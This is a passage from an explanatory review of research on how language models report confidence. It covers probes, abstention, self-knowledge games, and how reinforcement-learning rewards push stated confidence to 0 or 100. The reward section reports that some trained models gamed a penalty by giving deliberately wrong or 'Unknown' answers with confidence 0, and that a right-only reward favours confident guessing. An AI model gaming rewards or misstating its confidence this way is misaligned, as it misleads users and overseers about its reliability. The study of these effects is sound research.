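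Their experiments show that the confidence direction affects reports. Adding or subtracting multiples of it moved Llama 3.1 8B's average confidence on maths problems from 45% to as low as 18% or as high as 86%. The researchers then used the accuracy probe to choose how far to move the confidence on each question, which cut the calibration error from 14.9 to 3.7 percentage points. Because the researchers extracted the accuracy signal with their own probe and used it to set the target, this improvement is not evidence that the model can read that signal itself.

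In *Wired for Overconfidence*, Zhao, He and colleagues (2026) searched for the parts of two 3-billion-parameter models that raise their stated confidence. They measured how strongly each model favoured high numbers, such as 90, over low ones, such as 20, just before it reported its confidence. Blocking fewer than 1% of the connections they mapped removed 74% to 79% of this preference. The most important parts were mostly in the middle and later layers, and much the same parts mattered on different sets of questions.

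To find out what these parts respond to, the researchers replaced Qwen2.5-3B's wrong answers with other answers before asking for its confidence. The preference for high numbers fell by 8.5 points when they inserted the right answer, 7.7 when they inserted another plausible wrong answer, and 8.7 when they inserted an unrelated phrase. The preference therefore depended on whether the answer was the model's own, and little on whether it was correct. This is consistent with Kumaran's view that reported confidence follows the decision to commit to an answer.

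This conclusion applies to the cases the researchers selected, in which inserting the right answer sharply lowered the preference. They set aside the cases in which the right answer raised it. When they analysed those separately, the ten most important parts were all different from those in the selected cases. The model may therefore have one mechanism that inflates confidence in its own answers and another that responds to the truth.

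Weakening the parts of the model that inflate confidence greatly reduced calibration error, but this doesn't necessarily make the reports better at identifying mistakes. On one set of search questions, Qwen2.5-3B was right about 20% of the time. The best adjustment improved its Brier score from 0.485 to 0.159, but it would have scored about the same (0.16) by reporting 20% confidence for every answer.

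In the experiment with short stories, Mazzaccara and colleagues similarly found that Qwen3-4B was certain by default. Internal features that were active whether or not the story settled the question supported this default, and a small group of features specific to uncertainty had to override it. When the uncertainty features were too weak, the model replied confidently. Such a default could make nearly every confidence report high even if the model contained some information about uncertainty.

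### Information the model has but may not use

A probe can find information that the model doesn't use. Kumaran and colleagues could predict whether an answer was correct from the model's internal states at several positions in the text. At some of those positions, changing the state had no effect on reported confidence. A good probe score therefore doesn't show that the model could use the same information to report its confidence. The swap experiment is stronger evidence that the model uses such information, because changing the internal state also changed the report.

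The information may also be about the question rather than the model, as Kadavath and colleagues warned. Ghosh and colleagues compared their probes with a classifier that used only weighted word counts from the question. In 9 of 11 combinations of a model and a set of factual recall questions, this classifier predicted disagreement among repeated answers at least as well as the probe did at the first layer where it became informative.

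Deeper layers did better, and in all 11 combinations the best layer's probe outperformed the word counts, by 0.941 to 0.882 in one case. But the researchers had kept only combinations in which some layer beat the word counts, and picking the best of 21 layers favours the probe. The results are consistent with the layers containing information beyond the wording of the question, but they don't establish how much.

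Word counts don't explain every probe result. In *How LLMs Detect and Correct Their Own Errors* (2026), the words and lengths of both question and answer poorly predicted whether a model would judge its answer correct, change it, or get it right on a second attempt (AUROCs of 0.564 to 0.585). But Villuri and colleagues found that ten simple features of the answer's text matched or beat probes when models wrote their own answers, so researchers need to check for such shortcuts in each experiment.

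Villuri and colleagues also suggest comparing a probe with the model's output probabilities. If the probabilities separate the cases well, as they did for the model that always answered YES, a better cutoff may be enough to correct the answers. If only the probe separates them, the information is in the model but doesn't reach its output. If neither does, there may be no information to recover. They found this when a model had to track long routes on a grid, where the AUROC was 0.54 for the output probabilities and 0.58 for the probe.

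Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues (2026), in *Masked by Consensus*, tested more directly whether a model's internal state contains information about its own success that other models' states lack. They trained probes to predict whether a model would answer a question correctly, using either its own internal state or another model's state on the same question. Across all the questions, the probes generally did about as well with another model's state.

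One reason is that the models usually succeeded and failed on the same questions. Their outcomes matched on about 80% of factual questions and 75% of maths problems, so a probe could predict one model's success from signs that another would succeed. The researchers also tested the probes only on questions that one model got right and the other got wrong. There, a model's own state had an advantage of about 5% in every comparison on factual questions, but no consistent advantage on maths problems.

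## Whether stated confidence tracks correctness or willingness to commit

When a model reports 100, it might be estimating that its answer is almost certainly right, or it might be signaling that it is ready to stand by the answer, whether or not the evidence is good. The two usually go together, because a model should be readier to stand by answers that are more likely to be right. But a model may also stand by poorly supported answers and withdraw well-supported ones, and if its reports follow those choices, they are a poor guide to which answers are wrong.

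### Answering, rating and then deciding

Kumaran based an experiment on studies of rats to test whether a language model's stated confidence tracks correctness or willingness to commit. In the rat studies, a rat smells a mixture of two odours, goes left or right depending on which is stronger, and then either waits for a delayed reward or gives up and starts a new trial. In the version for language models, the model first answers a question. In a separate request, it sees its answer again and rates how likely it is to be correct, using ten labels or a number from 0 to 100. In a third request, it decides whether to commit by showing the answer to a user or abstain by saying "I don't know". The rating request doesn't mention abstaining, so the model can't fit its rating to the later choice.

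Four models answered without written reasoning: Gemma 3 27B, Gemma 4 31B, GPT-4o and Qwen3-235B. They took a four-option version of SimpleQA, a test of obscure facts, and science questions from MMLU-Pro. Four other set-ups reasoned in writing first: Gemini 3 Flash, Kimi K2, GPT-oss-120B and Qwen3-235B in its reasoning mode. These also took Humanity's Last Exam and the hard part of SuperGPQA, a graduate-level test, but gave their confidence only as labels.

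A model's decision to commit to an answer is itself a binary report, but it only weakly predicts whether the answer is correct. On SimpleQA, GPT-4o withdrew 85% of its wrong answers but also 65% of its right ones, which gives an AUROC of 0.60 under the formula for two-valued reports. Across the eight combinations of a non-reasoning model and a test, the AUROC ranges from 0.51 to 0.61. A confidence report that followed these decisions perfectly would therefore separate right answers from wrong ones only slightly better than chance.

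### The decision–truth gap

Kumaran measured how well each confidence signal predicted the later decision and how well it predicted correctness, on the same answers:

decision–truth gap = AUROC for the decision − AUROC for correctness

The first AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen answer the model committed to had higher confidence than a randomly chosen answer it withdrew. A gap above zero means confidence predicted whether the model would commit to an answer better than it predicted whether the answer was right.

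| Signal (non-reasoning models) | AUROC for correctness | Median gap | Range of gaps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten labels | 0.53 to 0.65 | 0.13 | 0.05 to 0.26 |
| Number from 0 to 100 | 0.51 to 0.68 | 0.20 | −0.05 to 0.25 |
| Calibrated token probability | 0.62 to 0.80 | 0.018 | −0.06 to 0.14 |

The median for numbers excludes Gemma 4 on MMLU-Pro, where nearly every report was 100. For the reasoning models, the median gap for labels was 0.16, and the gap was positive in 15 of 16 combinations. These models had their written reasoning in context both when they rated an answer and when they decided whether to commit, so its tone may have influenced both.

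The abstention prompt included a warning that some questions had no correct option and that it was "better to be safe than sorry". Without this warning, GPT-4o abstained on 35% of the SimpleQA questions instead of 72%, but the median gaps were similar, at 0.16 for labels, 0.20 for numbers and 0.01 for token probabilities. The gap therefore does not depend on the warning.

### Two explanations of the gap

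A gap can arise even if confidence is purely an estimate of correctness. When the imaginary model B from earlier used three confidence values, its reports had an AUROC of 0.838 for correctness. If B withdrew its 200 least reliable answers, every answer it kept would have higher confidence than every answer it withdrew, so the AUROC for the decision to keep or withdraw would be 1. The gap would be 0.162, close to the average of 0.16 across all of Kumaran's tests of stated confidence.

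Kumaran therefore compares two accounts. In the first, stated confidence is a noisy reading of the evidence that the answer is right, and the model abstains when it falls below a threshold. In the second, stated confidence is the sum of that evidence and a separate component, unrelated to correctness, that inclines the model to commit or abstain.

To separate the two accounts, Kumaran used the calibrated token probability as a stand-in for the evidence. Kumaran fitted a straight line to predict stated confidence from token probability, then subtracted each prediction from the actual stated confidence. Kumaran expected the remainder to predict nothing under the first account, and to predict the decision but not correctness under the second.

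The part of the confidence labels not shared with the token probability predicted the decision in all eight combinations of a non-reasoning model and a test, with a median AUROC of 0.64. Its median AUROC for correctness was 0.49, about chance. The part of the token probability not shared with the labels predicted both correctness (0.69) and the decision (0.63). Kumaran concludes that stated confidence includes a component tied to commitment and not to correctness.

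The test doesn't fully rule out the first account. In that account, the model abstains when its noisy reading falls below the threshold, so noise that raises the reading also makes the model more likely to commit. The remainder would contain this noise, so it would predict the decision without predicting correctness, as Kumaran found. The remainder would predict neither only if the noise affected the report but not the decision.

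The result shows that stated confidence and later decisions share something unrelated to correctness. This could be a disposition to commit, or a mistaken estimate of correctness that the model then acts on. People also stand by answers they have misjudged, yet their confidence is still an attempt to estimate whether they are right. Kumaran accepts that stated confidence can count as confidence, and that it separates right answers from wrong ones somewhat better than chance.

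Under either explanation, someone looking for mistakes by these non-reasoning models would learn very little more about correctness from a stated 100 if they could see token probabilities. When Kumaran predicted correctness from all three signals together, the token probability contributed between 42% and 87% of the explained variation. The stated reports usually added very little, with a median of 2%.

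This result doesn't carry over to the reasoning models. Token probabilities were available in seven of the 16 combinations, and in four of those the labels separated right answers from wrong ones better than the token probabilities did. For Qwen3-235B on MMLU-Pro, the labels scored 0.70 and the token probability 0.54. After written reasoning, the token probability mostly reflects a conclusion the model has already reached, so it is a poor stand-in for the evidence, which weakens the attempt to separate the two accounts.

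### The decision inside the model

Kumaran also trained probes on the state of Gemma 4 31B just after its answer, before any request to commit or abstain. One probe predicted the later decision with an AUROC of 0.94, and another predicted correctness with an AUROC of 0.66. In Gemma 3 27B the figures were 0.95 and 0.64. At the end of the question, before the options and the answer, the decision probe for Gemma 4 reached only 0.68, so most of the information about the decision appears later.

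When Kumaran placed Gemma 4's answers along the direction that best predicted the decision, they formed two clusters. The smaller held 15.7% of the answers, close to the 15.3% on which the model abstained. If the clusters are real, a two-valued report could accurately reflect a two-valued internal state, but that state would track whether the model will commit to an answer rather than whether the answer is correct. The method may exaggerate the clustering, however, because a probe that separates two classes in a space with thousands of dimensions tends to push the cases it was fitted to into two clusters. The AUROC of 0.94 is firmer evidence because it was measured on answers that weren't used to fit the probe.

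To test for a causal effect, Kumaran compared Gemma 4's average internal state after its 100 highest-rated answers with its average state after its 100 lowest-rated ones. The difference is a direction in the space of internal states. Kumaran removed the part of it that matched a similar direction for token probability, then added the rest to the model's state as it was deciding whether to commit. On 200 other questions, pushing the state towards low confidence made the model abstain more often. Pushing it towards high confidence had a smaller effect, perhaps because the model rarely abstained anyway.

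Kumaran ran this experiment only on Gemma 4. It supports the view that ratings and decisions depend on a shared internal state, but it doesn't show what that state represents. If the direction represents a belief that the answer is right, strengthening that belief should also make the model commit more often.

### Confidence affects abstention

In the study that produced the ten-label ratings described earlier, Kumaran and colleagues mainly wanted to find out whether models use confidence at all when they abstain. GPT-4o got 63.7% of the four-option questions right. When given the same questions with a fifth option, to abstain, it abstained 56.6% of the time. It got 69.1% of the remaining questions right, so abstaining on more than half the questions raised its accuracy by about five percentage points.

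The token probability of the first answer predicted abstention better than the question's difficulty, its topic, or how easily a search could find relevant text, with an effect about ten times as large. At a calibrated confidence of 77%, GPT-4o was equally likely to answer or abstain. The ten-label ratings also helped predict abstention in all four models tested, even after the researchers accounted for token probability.

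The researchers then changed Gemma 3 27B's internal state directly. The model abstained on 66.5% of the questions under the strongest push towards low confidence, 28.2% with no push, and 7.0% under the strongest push towards high confidence. They attribute about two-thirds of the effect to a shift in confidence from the option to abstain to the real answers, and about a quarter to a change in how the model turns confidence into a decision.

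The swing is large partly because of the method. The researchers found the direction by comparing questions where the best answer was much more probable than abstaining with questions where it was only slightly more probable. The direction therefore reflects the model's tendency to abstain as well as its confidence in an answer. Their measure of the shift in confidence also includes the change in the probability of abstaining, which is nearly the same as the outcome they wanted to explain.

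With the push towards low confidence, Gemma 3 answered only a third of the questions and got 59.2% of those right. With the opposite push, it answered 93% and got 53.7% right. The model's choice of which questions to answer was only a little better than random. A probe of its state just before it answered also predicted correctness poorly, with an AUROC of 0.59. The researchers conclude that confidence signals drive abstention, and that the model has no privileged access to whether it is right.

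In the last part of the study, the researchers told models to abstain when their confidence was below a stated threshold. GPT-4o abstained more as the threshold rose, but it was much too cautious. At 80% confidence, it should have answered whenever the threshold was below 80%, but it was as likely to abstain as to answer at a threshold of 46%. The fitted rule also implies that at confidence below about 54%, it would usually abstain even with a threshold of zero. If a model's "sure" or "not sure" follows a rule like this, "not sure" may mean only that the model needs high confidence before it says "sure".

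### When the stakes change

Changing the penalty for a mistake could, in principle, show whether a stated 100 reflects an estimate of correctness or willingness to commit. An estimate of correctness shouldn't depend on the penalty, whereas willingness to commit should fall as the penalty rises. When Wang and colleagues varied the penalty, stated confidence hardly changed, as expected of an estimate of correctness. But the models' decisions hardly changed either, so reports that followed willingness to commit would have been just as steady, and the experiment doesn't distinguish the two.

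Wang and colleagues also counted how often a model's decision was the best one given its stated confidence. On Humanity's Last Exam, with penalties of 10 points or more, the share was 12% for DeepSeek-V3.2 in its reasoning mode and 62% for Gemini 2.5 Flash. A higher share does not indicate self-knowledge. A model that answered every question and always reported 100 would score 100% however many of its answers were wrong, because answering is always the best choice at a stated confidence of 100.

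These results are consistent with the evidence that confidence affects abstention. A model can abstain on the questions it is least sure of and still ignore the penalty for mistakes when deciding how many to skip. The format may also matter. Moon describes earlier research in which frontier models did refuse more as the penalty grew, and chose better when they were given only the decision about whether to answer, or when they split the task into answering, estimating confidence and calculating the expected score. In another study Moon cites, models responded far more to a reward for abstaining than to a penalty for mistakes. Wang and colleagues note that a model's internal probability may match its decisions better than its stated confidence does.

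### Tracking accuracy or consistency

Training a model to predict its own accuracy is a more direct way to tie its confidence to correctness. In *LLMs learn different forms of metacognition*, Yax, Palminteri and Oudeyer (2026) trained ten small open models to predict their accuracy before answering multiple-choice questions on science, medicine and arithmetic. The researchers read the prediction from a probe trained together with the model, so the results concern a trained internal signal, not a number the model writes.

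They defined accuracy on a question as the probability the model gave to the right option. They also measured how concentrated its probabilities were, whichever option they favoured:

consistency = 1 − H / log M

where H is the entropy of the probabilities and M is the number of options. Consistency is 1 if the model always picks the same option and 0 if it picks at random.

Before training, the models' written percentages had a correlation of 0.04 with accuracy on topics held out of training. After training, the probe's predictions had a correlation of 0.73. The researchers acknowledge that part of this gain may come from replacing written numbers with a probe.

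Whether the trained signal tracked accuracy or consistency more closely depended on the subject. On held-out medical topics, Qwen3.5-9B's predictions correlated 0.81 with its accuracy and 0.94 with its consistency. On held-out arithmetic, the correlations were 0.99 with accuracy and 0.84 with consistency. Yax and colleagues think the reason is distance from the training data. The held-out arithmetic was easy multiplication, and the training questions included harder multiplication. The held-out medical topics, such as ophthalmology, were further from anything in training.

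Two further results support this explanation. When models trained on arithmetic moved to science or medicine, their predictions tracked consistency rather than accuracy. Across nearly 39,000 test questions, the predictions moved closer to consistency and further from accuracy as the questions became less similar to the training set. The models learned to track consistency early in training, and learned how accurate they were on particular kinds of question only later.

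Consistency is a useful guide when a model is good at a task, because most of its consistent answers are right. It is misleading when the model consistently gives the same wrong answer. Suppose a model gives one of four options a probability of 97% and each of the others 1%. Its consistency is 0.88 whether the favoured option is right or wrong, but its accuracy is 97% if the option is right and 1% if it is wrong. A prediction of accuracy based only on consistency must be the same in both cases. On the medical questions, Qwen3.5-9B never predicted an accuracy below 25%, the rate expected from random guessing, although its accuracy on many of them was close to zero.

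Yax and colleagues suggest that a model may have no internal sign of errors like these, because it can hold a false belief as firmly as a true one. Their argument is sound for consistency, but firm knowledge and firm error could still differ internally in some other way, and the trained models did learn to tell the two apart on familiar kinds of question. The researchers compare that skill to that of an outside observer who has watched the model answer similar questions and remembers how well it did.

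A model whose stated confidence follows the consistency of its answers could report 100 very often, even if its reports did not distinguish correct answers from incorrect ones. Consistency would be near its maximum both for errors the model repeats and for questions it reliably answers correctly, so a 100 would mean that the model would give the same answer again.

Yax and colleagues note that the willingness to commit that Kumaran describes might be comparable to consistency. The two can't be identical, because Kumaran's labels still predicted the decision after controlling for the token probability of the model's answer, which already measures much of the model's consistency when it picks an option without reasoning.

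### Self-knowledge without stated numbers

Researchers can also test for self-knowledge without asking for a confidence report, by giving the model a task it can do well only if it can predict which questions it will get right. *Do frontier LLMs know what they know*, an interim report on the discussion forum LessWrong, describes two such games. In the Delegate Game, a model sees how often a teammate has answered correctly, then either answers each new question or passes it to the teammate, aiming to maximise the team's total of right answers. The teammate's record sets the confidence threshold for answering, which a keep-or-withdraw prompt leaves unspecified. If the teammate is right 60% of the time, the model should answer only when its own chance of being right is above 60%.

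Each model had already answered every question, so the researchers could compare its decisions with whether those earlier answers were right. The correlation between the two would be 1 for perfect self-knowledge and 0 for none. Most models scored above zero on each of four question sets, but the highest score was 0.32. Cacioli's validity screen uses the same correlation, and its worked example of 1,000 answers scored 0.49.

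The cut mattered greatly. Grok 3 and Gemini 2.0 Flash delegated too often, while GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash delegated too rarely. Only Claude Sonnet 3.5 beat the better fixed strategy for its teammate, either always answering or always delegating, and it did so on only two of the question sets. A model can therefore have some self-knowledge and still make binary decisions that are no better than a fixed strategy.

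A model could also do well in this game by recognising questions that are hard for everyone. In *Evidence for Limited Metacognition in LLMs*, Ackerman (2025) ran the games on 17 models and controlled for the topic, length and other visible features of each question and, for some models, the model's own estimate of how many college-educated people would know the answer. With these controls, the highest correlation between earlier correctness and the decision to answer was 0.3. Many models still had correlations above zero, and newer ones tended to do better, so recognising hard questions probably doesn't account for all of their success.

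When Ackerman replaced earlier correctness with the entropy of the model's probabilities over the options, the best correlation rose to nearly 0.5. Low entropy is what Yax and colleagues call high consistency, so the models' decisions seem to follow how consistent their answers are more closely than whether those answers are right. Part of the difference may arise because the token probabilities predicted correctness only moderately well, with AUROCs between 0.5 and 0.75.

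The Second Chance Game tests whether a model knows what it would answer. The prompt tells the model that its earlier answer to a question was wrong, without showing the answer, and asks for a different one. A model that can work out what it said before should avoid that option. To allow for changes caused by the new wording, the researchers compared the results with those from a prompt saying that the earlier answer had been lost. Even the best models changed their answers only about a quarter as much as they should have. GPT-4.1 gave the strongest evidence of this ability, often switching to the option it had rated second. But it was weaker than GPT-4o at deciding when to delegate, which depends on knowing whether its answer would be right.

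## How training pushes confidence to the extremes, and how it can spread it out

A model with finely graded information about its answers can still learn to report only 0 or 100, because some ways of scoring confidence reward extreme reports. Suppose a model believes that an answer has a 60% chance of being right, and its developers score the report by 1 − |confidence − correctness|, with both on the same 0-to-1 scale as in the Brier score. A report of c earns c if the answer is right and 1 − c if it is wrong, so on average it earns

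0.6 × c + 0.4 × (1 − c) = 0.4 + 0.2c

This keeps rising until c reaches 1, so the model does best by reporting 100. Squaring the difference, as the Brier score does, makes 60 the best report.

| Report | Average score with the absolute difference | Average score with the squared difference |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| 50 | 0.50 | 0.75 |
| 60 | 0.52 | 0.76 |
| 100 | 0.60 | 0.60 |

With the absolute difference, the best report is 100 for any belief above 50% and 0 for any belief below it. The imaginary model B, whose three groups of answers were 97.5%, 65% and 25% reliable, would report 100 on the first two groups and 0 on the third, the same reports that made it indistinguishable from model C.

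### Evidence from a reward that uses the absolute difference

Developers often train confidence by reinforcement learning, in which a model writes replies, software scores them, and training makes the high-scoring replies more probable. One such method, DCPO, scores confidence by its absolute difference from a target. The target combines whether this answer was right with the share of right answers in a group of answers to the same question.

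Suppose the mixture is half and half, and the model gets a question right 60% of the time. The target is then about 80 for right answers and 30 for wrong ones. The average absolute difference is smallest at the more common target, so the best report is 80. With this mixture, a report between 25 and 75 is never the best.

Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026) argue in *On the Effectiveness of Reward Functions in Reinforcement Learning for Confidence Calibration* that the best report under DCPO is not calibrated, and the arithmetic supports them. *Beyond Verbalized Confidence* describes that report as calibrated.

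The results in *Beyond Verbalized Confidence* suggest that DCPO pushed one model to the ends of the scale. If every report is 0 or 100, the expected calibration error equals the Brier score. For a Qwen3-8B model trained with DCPO on coding problems, both scores were 0.153 on coding tests and 0.205 on maths tests, and they differed by at most 0.004 on each of the 11 test sets. For a model trained with a Brier reward, the expected calibration error on the coding tests was 0.075 and the Brier score was 0.146.

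The DCPO model still had finer information than it reported. Replacing each printed number with an average weighted by the digits' probabilities raised its AUROC on the coding tests from 0.776 to 0.849. The calibration error barely changed, so these averages must also have been close to 0 or 1, but they ranked the answers better.

This suggests that the incentive operates in real training, but it isn't conclusive because DCPO differs from the other methods in more than its use of the absolute difference. The version trained on maths had clearly different calibration and Brier scores on maths tests (0.217 and 0.198), so the reward doesn't always produce such extreme reports.

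### Rewarding only right answers

The usual reward for training models to reason is 1 for a right answer and 0 for anything else. Like ordinary exam marking, this favors guessing over not answering, and *Why Language Models Hallucinate* points out that a model that always guesses will outscore a similar one that admits when it is unsure. Suppose two models know the answers to 700 of 1,000 questions. The first replies "I don't know" to the other 300, while the second guesses and gets 60 of them right. The second scores 760 and the first 700, although the second gave 240 wrong answers.

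The argument explains why a model would guess, but not why it would report 100 on its guesses. A right-or-wrong reward ignores the stated confidence, so a model could guess, report 20, and get the same reward.

In practice, though, confidence can rise under this reward. *Beyond Binary Rewards* trained Qwen2.5-7B on questions that require facts from several paragraphs, rewarding only right answers and never asking for confidence. When the model was asked for its confidence after training, it got 63.0% of the questions right, its calibration error and Brier score were both 0.37, and its AUROC was 0.50. A model with that accuracy would get the same three scores by reporting 100 every time.

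The same thing happened on six other tests. After training, the model's accuracy on them was 53.9%, its Brier score was 0.46, and its AUROC was again 0.50. Its calibration error rose from 0.40 to 0.46. On the original task, calibration error fell from 0.53 to 0.37, but accuracy rose by 23 percentage points, which is enough to explain the improvement. The reward could not have favored a report of 100 directly, so the rise in confidence was a side effect of something else in the training, which the experiment doesn't identify.

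### Adding a Brier penalty

The same researchers then trained a model with a method called RLCR, which subtracts a Brier penalty from the reward for a right answer:

reward = y − (c − y)²

where y is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. If an answer's chance of being right is p, the average reward is p² − (c − p)². This is highest when c equals p, so an honest report is best. With an honest report, the average reward is p², so the model also does best by giving the answer most likely to be right.

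The reward for right answers is essential because, with the Brier penalty alone, a model could avoid every penalty by giving a deliberately wrong answer and reporting 0. Tan and colleagues tested whether models learn to do this by training Qwen2.5 3B with several rewards. For each one, the table shows the average reward for an honest attempt at a question the model has a 30% chance of getting right, and the trained model's accuracy on the hardest group of questions in a reading test.

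| Reward | Honest attempt, reporting 30 | Deliberately wrong answer, reporting 0 | Accuracy after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right answers only | 0.30 | 0 | 21.0% |
| Right answers minus the Brier penalty | 0.09 | 0 | 20.3% |
| Right answers minus twice the Brier penalty | −0.12 | 0 | 9.6% |
| Brier penalty only | −0.21 | 0 | 0.0% |

With the doubled penalty, a deliberately wrong answer earns more reward on average whenever the chance of being right is below 50%. Accuracy had its largest relative drop on the hardest questions, which is consistent with this incentive. The doubled penalty hardly changed accuracy on one set of maths problems but reduced it almost to zero on another.

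Some of the trained models replied "Unknown" with a confidence of 0. If the software marks "Unknown" as wrong, this extreme report has no calibration error, but a model can give it without knowing which questions it could have answered.

RLCR avoided this problem. On the questions about several paragraphs, the model's accuracy was 62.1%, almost the same as with the right-or-wrong reward. Its calibration error was 0.03, and its AUROC was 0.69. Its Brier score was 0.21, slightly better than the 0.235 it would have got by always reporting its average accuracy.

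The training therefore added some information to the reports. Part of it may have come from the questions, because the researchers had removed one or both of the relevant paragraphs from two-thirds of them. A model could lower its confidence when evidence was missing, without using any information about its own reliability. But AUROC also rose from 0.54 to 0.68 on the six other tests, so the improvement wasn't limited to questions with missing paragraphs.

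Even a reward that is highest on average when a model reports the true probability can leave the model too confident or too cautious. Tan and colleagues compared rewards of this kind that penalize overestimates and underestimates differently. With some, a report 20 points too high is penalized less than one 20 points too low. Models trained with these rewards tended to be more overconfident than those trained with the ordinary Brier penalty, and models trained only for right answers were the most overconfident. The pattern held across most combinations of model and task. This is good evidence that the shape of the reward affects reported confidence, although the comparison didn't include a plain absolute-difference reward.

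### Why rarely used numbers get little training

Even with a good reward, a model has to try a confidence value before training can reward it. In the maths study by Wang and colleagues, the three models began with fewer than 5% of their reports below 50%. The researchers call the distribution of reports before reinforcement learning the confidence prior, and argue that it is hard to train a model out of a narrow one.

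1. The model writes eight replies to a question, each with an answer and a confidence value drawn according to the model's probabilities.
2. Software scores the replies. Training makes those with above-average scores more probable and the others less probable.
3. The average push on a confidence value is its probability times the gap between its expected score and the average score.
4. A rare value therefore gets only a small push, even if it would score much better than the usual one.
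5. The usual value also gets only a small push, because it makes up nearly all of the average and so can't be far from it.

In symbols, the push on value i is

q_i × (u_i − ū)

where q_i is its probability, u_i is its expected score, and ū is the average score over all values.

Suppose an answer has a 30% chance of being right, and the model reports 95 with probability 0.98 and 30 with probability 0.02. Under the Brier penalty, a report of 95 scores −0.63 on average and a report of 30 scores −0.21. Training's push towards 30 is only 0.008. If the model used the two values equally often, the push would be 0.106, about 13 times as large. With eight replies, there is an 85% chance that the model never reports 30.

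The argument implies that learning starts slowly, but it can still succeed, because every small push makes the better value a little more common, which makes the next push larger. But training runs are finite. Wang and colleagues trained for only 160 steps and found that the models kept using a narrow range of values throughout.

The researchers tracked RLCR, DCPO and CoCA during training. Calibration error fell from about 0.25 to 0.08–0.14, but AUROC also fell, from 0.71–0.74 to 0.64–0.68. They conclude that the models moved the few confidence values they usually reported closer to average accuracy without learning to separate right answers from wrong ones.

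Discrimination didn't improve in the training curves, but it did on the final maths tests. Across eight tests, average AUROC rose from 0.719 before training to 0.824 after training with RLCR, though on one hard test, MinervaMath, it barely changed, from 0.608 to 0.616. The training curves may differ because the training software discarded questions on which all eight answers were right or all were wrong. If the curves cover only the remaining questions, they leave out the cases that are easiest to separate.

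### Teaching a wider range before reinforcement learning

Wang and colleagues address the narrow starting range with an extra stage of training, CalibSFT, which shows the model examples of many different confidence values before reinforcement learning begins. They sampled 50 answers to each of 36,915 maths questions and gave every answer a target confidence:

target = 0.5 × share of the 50 answers that were right + 0.5 × y

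If the model got a question right 30 times out of 50, the target is 80 for each right answer and 30 for each wrong one. The average target for the question is still 60, its success rate. Half of each target depends on whether that answer is right, so no wrong answer has a higher target than a right one, even across different questions.

The researchers then chose 349 examples for each of 100 target confidence values, so that low and middle values were as common as high ones. They trained the model on the confidence values in all the examples, but on the reasoning and answers only when the answer was correct, to avoid teaching it bad mathematics.

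Used alone, this stage raised the model's calibration error on grade-school maths problems from 0.034 to 0.306. The model answered 94.6% of these problems correctly, so it could be overconfident by only about five points, and most of the error had to be underconfidence. The stage also lowered the model's AUROC on general questions outside mathematics from 0.657 to 0.612.

Reinforcement learning corrected much of this. With RLCR, starting from CalibSFT gave better results than starting from the original model.

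| Measure | Maths, RLCR alone | Maths, CalibSFT then RLCR | General questions, RLCR alone | General questions, CalibSFT then RLCR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calibration error | 0.145 | 0.086 | 0.312 | 0.182 |
| AUROC | 0.824 | 0.863 | 0.694 | 0.713 |
| Share of the three most common values | 68% | 21% | 66% | 10% |

CalibSFT also improved average calibration and discrimination with the four other training methods the researchers tried. When they repeated the RLCR and DCPO comparisons with three random seeds, the improvements were much larger than the variation between runs.

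On general questions, the variety of the reports rose from the equivalent of an even spread over 7 values to an even spread over 73. The AUROC, which measures how well the reports separate right answers from wrong ones, rose by only 0.02, so most of the new variation did not help with that separation.

A comparison of formats gives a similar picture. The researchers repeated CalibSFT and RLCR with four sets of permitted reports.

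| Permitted reports | AUROC on maths | AUROC on general questions |
|---|---|---|
| Low, medium or high | 0.796 | 0.677 |
| 0 to 9 | 0.841 | 0.694 |
| 0 to 1 in steps of 0.05 | 0.861 | 0.712 |
| 0 to 1 in steps of 0.01 | 0.863 | 0.713 |

Going from three values to 21 helped noticeably, while going from 21 to 101 made almost no difference to discrimination.

### A model trained to report 5 or 95

Cacioli accidentally trained Gemma 3 4B to report almost only two confidence values while trying to make its confidence more informative. Before this training, the model almost always stated confidence at the top of the scale, although its internal signals separated right answers from wrong ones much better than its stated confidence did.

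Cacioli had the model answer 2,000 trivia questions ten times each and used the number of right answers to set a confidence target for each question. The target was 95% for ten right answers, 5% for none, and in between for the rest. Each training example paired the model's most common answer to a question with that question's target.

The preregistered plan was to train only on questions where the most common answer was right, so that the model wouldn't learn wrong answers. This left 1,107 questions, nearly all with high targets. The model learned to report high confidence regardless of the question. Its AUROC fell from 0.554 to 0.509 on 1,000 new questions, and 98.4% of its reports were at the top of the scale. Under the preregistered rules, this result meant the project should stop.

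Cacioli then tried again with all 2,000 questions, including those the model usually got wrong. On new questions, the model reported 5% confidence on 494 answers, of which 110 (22.3%) were right, and 95% on 498 answers, of which 384 (77.1%) were right.

| | Right | Wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reports 95 | 384 | 114 | 498 |
| Reports 5 | 110 | 384 | 494 |
| Total | 494 | 498 | 992 |

The hit rate is 384/494, or 0.777, and the false-alarm rate is 114/498, or 0.229. The AUROC is therefore (1 + 0.777 − 0.229)/2 = 0.774, which matches Cacioli's figure. The reports are far more informative than before, but they are too extreme, with a calibration error of about 0.18. Relabelling the high reports as 77 and the low ones as 22 would remove that error on these answers.

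To check that the improvement came from the targets, Cacioli trained another copy of the model on the same questions and answers but shuffled the confidence targets. That copy's AUROC was 0.501, close to chance, so learning the format of the reports was not enough to produce the improvement.

There are good reasons to be cautious about the second attempt, which wasn't in the registered plan and which Cacioli presents as exploratory. It used one model and one training run. The training also lowered the model's accuracy on the new questions from 57.2% to 49.7%, so the reports before and after training cover different sets of answers. On multiple-choice exam questions, which weren't in the training, the AUROC was only 0.616.

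The concern that Kadavath and colleagues raised also applies here, since the model might have learned only which trivia questions are hard.

### Where two-valued targets come from

The model's ten answers were all right or all wrong on 84.6% of the questions, so most of its training targets were one of two values, and it learned to use those two. For the same reason, 61% of the original targets in the larger study by Wang and colleagues were exactly 0 or 1.

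The way software chooses which report to print can make reports still more extreme. Training on written examples teaches a model how probable each report is. Suppose that, among answers that look alike to the model, 70% have a target of 95 and 30% have a target of 5. A perfectly trained model would give "95" a probability of 0.7. Software that always prints the most probable report, as Cacioli's did, would print 95 every time. As with the absolute-difference score, the report is the high value whenever the model's estimate is above 50%. Cacioli scored only the printed numbers, so the experiment doesn't show whether this model's probabilities were graded.

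### When extreme reports are warranted

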